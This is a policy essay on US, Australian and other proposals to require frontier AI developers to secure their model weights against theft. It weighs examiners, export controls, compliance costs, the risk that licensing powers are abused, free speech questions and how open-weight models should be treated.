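*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, bases its design on the oversight of banks and nuclear plants. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. A team of federal examiners would then work inside each leading developer, with full access to its buildings and models. Among other things, they would check that the safeguards protect the models from theft.

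Permanent examiners could see what a yearly auditor misses, such as engineers who skip the second approval when a deadline is near. However, the proposal specifies penalties only for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored the examiners' advice about a civilian model.

Several other bills would do little against theft. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. This compulsory review would replace the voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409, but reviewers would still assess what a model can do rather than how well its developer protects it. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to shut down their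 systems, but that would not stop a stolen copy running on another computer.

Australia may move faster. On 10 November its government announced that it would require frontier developers to maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", with a new regulator and significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government hasn't published draft legislation, thresholds or a start date.

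Some developers want rules too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, and the services that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. Including the hosts is sensible, because they often hold copies of the weights. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would provide for independent evaluations and let judges suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

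Other groups want the companies to have less influence. A September 2026 coalition letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards.

Any such law would need Republican votes. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it hasn't passed lapse. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that a bill needs 60 senators to get past a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. Even if every Democrat voted for a security bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and eleven Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto by Trump. He has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond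 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Wiblin thinks weight security is one of the few subjects that could win such a majority. He suggests that Congress make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. He also thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights, but he cites no documented case.

### Conditions in defence contracts

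Congress has taken a step towards the second design. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address insiders, suppliers and theft, and model weights are among the things it must protect.

This is unusually direct for an American law, but it binds only companies that want defence contracts. The framework is meant to build on existing programmes such as the department's certification scheme for contractors, whose outside assessments are on hold. If that pause extends to the AI framework, developers will mostly assess themselves.

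The debate over the act for fiscal 2027 has been about chips. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating provisions to tighten limits on exports to China. One of these, the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Such limits reduce what a Chinese thief can do with a stolen model but don't make the model any harder to steal.

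### Export controls

For a few months, the United States had a rule on exporting model weights. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to most of the world, with broad exemptions for companies from the United States and close allies. It did not cover published weights. It also let foreign data centres get standing approval to buy American chips if they met conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and staff.

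On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It called the rule too complex and bureaucratic.

The export licence itself would have stopped few thefts, because a spy wouldn't apply for one. The conditions on data centres were more useful. They could have protected weights that American companies chose to keep abroad, and the government could have enforced them by withholding the chips that every data centre needs. But export law applies only when something crosses a border or goes to a foreigner, so it would have done almost nothing to protect weights on a poorly secured server in California.

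Current export control proposals concern chips and rented computing power. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule barring Chinese developers from using restricted chips in overseas data centres. A new rule could copy the old conditions and require anyone who hosts American weights abroad to meet a named security level.

### The burden on smaller developers

Security rules have fixed costs, which weigh more on a small company than on Google. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that the bill covers only companies that invest heavily in AI. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says in a statement that this lets smaller innovators build new technologies without "unnecessary federal red tape".

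This is a good answer for paperwork and audits. The assessment that small defence contractors complained about cost $593,800, which is less than 0.1% of the $1 billion that the smallest covered developer has spent on AI. It's a weaker answer for protection against foreign states, because a developer that only just qualifies spends about $333 million a year on AI in total, less than the $427 million of security in the earlier hypothetical example.

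A government could pay part of that cost or offer shared secure data centres. It shouldn't exempt the company, because a stolen model does the same harm whoever built it. A developer that can't afford to protect a dangerous model could also train a less dangerous one.

### Losing ground to China

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the June draft, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). She was arguing for a federal law instead of fifty different state laws, but others could make the same objection to any rule that slows American research.

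The objection has some force for security in particular, since strict access limits and isolated networks do slow engineers down. But a theft could give China the lead that the objection is meant to protect. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, strict security slows their research by 5%, and a theft would erase their whole lead. They would lose about 0.6 months of progress a year to the security measures. Even if only the lead mattered, the measures would be worthwhile if they reduced the yearly chance of such a theft by more than ten percentage points. If they slowed research by 20%, they would have to reduce that chance by more than forty points.

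These numbers are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. Light measures such as deleting spare copies are easily worthwhile. The most burdensome ones may not be, unless a state is likely to attempt theft or a stolen model would do serious harm beyond the lost lead. Distillation and open releases also weaken the case, because they let Chinese companies catch up without stealing.

### Standards that age, and the case for a light touch

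Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, is one of the best-known advocates of lighter rules. His paper that year, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the government authorise and oversee private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. In return, certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

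There are good arguments for this approach to preventing theft. Nobody can yet show which measures keep a top intelligence service away from an AI model, so a detailed law would mostly make today's guesses binding. Engineers would spend their time proving that they had followed it, and a company with a better idea would have to ask permission to use it. Competing certifiers, by contrast, could try different methods and drop the bad ones. The government's record is also discouraging, since officials left the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for over a decade. The things developers most clearly lack are experienced testers, staff vetting and intelligence about attackers, and the government could provide all three without imposing requirements.

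The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* makes similar arguments. It prefers the usual practice of the standards agency NIST, which writes mostly voluntary guidance with help from companies and keeps revising it.

These are strong reasons not to put technical instructions into a statute, but weaker reasons for letting companies choose whether to participate. Protection from lawsuits over theft is a small reward, because victims could rarely trace their losses to a stolen model anyway. Certifiers that compete for clients also have the same reason as the payment-card scanners to be lenient.

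The FRONTIER Act keeps the private verifiers but makes the largest developers use them. The government can revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete or the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. The law could stay up to date even longer if it required a result, such as stopping the attackers that RAND's SL3 describes. Better AI tools will make those attackers more dangerous, but the attacks used to test defences would get harder too, so nobody would have to amend the law.

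Some of the necessary measures hardly go out of date. McKinney and Python (2026) point out in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that long-established security practices already apply to the recent cases of AI breaching websites. The same is true of basic measures against theft, such as a second login step.

### Power over who may build AI

An agency that licenses AI developers could favour the companies it likes and punish its critics. Large companies might also capture it and use the rules to keep out rivals.

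Recent events make this more than a theoretical worry. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lau and colleagues report that in November the president and vice president pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate the chief executive they had just lost. An administration willing to intervene in companies this way would find a licensing power very useful.

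But it did all this without a licensing law, so the absence of such a law offers little protection. A narrow statute might restrain officials more. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can seek a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the suspension order, and can then go to court. The Act also forbids other federal officials from restricting a frontier model on the same grounds. Anthropic's draft goes further by requiring a judge to order the suspension.

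The objection is most convincing against broad licences. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, still only an outline, would require any AI company worth at least $1 billion to get Congress's permission to operate and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Such a company would have good reason to avoid displeasing Congress, especially as renewal approached.

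A regulator needs only limited powers to prevent theft. Its inspectors must be able to enter the building, test the defences and order repairs. If the company refuses, the government could bar it from training on the badly protected machines until it fixes them. The government would need no say over the model's purpose or its answers to users.

### Audits that help attackers

A published list of a developer's weak points would help spies. The usual solution is to publish only whether the company passed and give the details to the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must set up a secure way to submit assessments, and companies may redact what they publish if they justify the redactions.

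This doesn't entirely solve the problem, because a regulator that holds detailed reports on every leading developer becomes a target itself. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel agency. The FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports, which would give hackers more places to steal them from.

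Keeping the detailed reports at the company and letting examiners read them there would be safer. The government would hold only the verdict, the deadline for repairs and enough evidence to defend the decision in court. Examiners with full access could also become insider threats, so they should face the same vetting as the company's staff, and no examiner should be able to copy the weights without someone else's involvement.

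### Free speech

Ordinary security rules raise few First Amendment problems, because a duty to keep a file secure doesn't stop anyone from speaking. A law that required a licence to publish weights would raise more.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence to publish encryption code. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that this was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. In 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

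It's harder to see a file of a trillion numbers as speech, since nobody can read it. The government could rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a court upheld a ban on posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Requiring a licence for weights that can help build biological weapons might survive on similar reasoning, but requiring one for all powerful models would be much easier to challenge. These cases are about code that people write, so they don't settle the question for weights.

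Light regulation could be more open to a First Amendment challenge than inspections. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define terms such as hate speech. A company could make the same argument against a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The argument would probably be weaker against a duty to report plain facts, such as how many employees can copy the weights, and weaker still against inspections.

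### Models whose weights are public

Rules against theft make no sense for weights that anyone may download. A duty to limit access would amount to a ban on publishing them, and companies would have no unauthorised copying to report.

The FRONTIER Act draws the line with the word "nonpublic". Unlike "unreleased", the term in the White House pledges and the state laws, it clearly covers closed models that are already on sale. A rule would still have to deal with some awkward cases:

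| Situation | Should the duty against theft apply? |
| --- | --- |
| The company sells access but keeps the weights | Yes |
| It shares the weights with a few partners under contract | Yes, and the partners should have to protect them too |
| It plans to publish the weights next month | Yes, because plans change |
| It has published a small model and kept a larger one | Only for the larger one |
| It has published a model but kept a version without safeguards | Yes, for the version it kept, if that version adds danger |
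| Somebody has stolen the weights and posted them online | Guarding the remaining copies achieves little, but the duty to report and any penalty should remain |

The last row shows why a law should define public weights as those the developer chose to publish. If the definition covered any weights people could download, a company that failed to prevent a theft could escape its security duties once the stolen weights were posted online.

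A rule could also exempt closed models that are less capable than a downloadable model, as the European code does. The January 2025 export rule made a similar exception. The comparison should cover each dangerous ability separately.

This line creates a loophole, because a company could avoid the cost of protecting a dangerous model by publishing it. The decision to publish therefore needs its own rule. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists "stronger safeguards for irreversible release" among the gaps in British regulation. The FRONTIER Act gives the release of a model's weights as an example of a substantial change that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Such an assessment would be useful only before the release.
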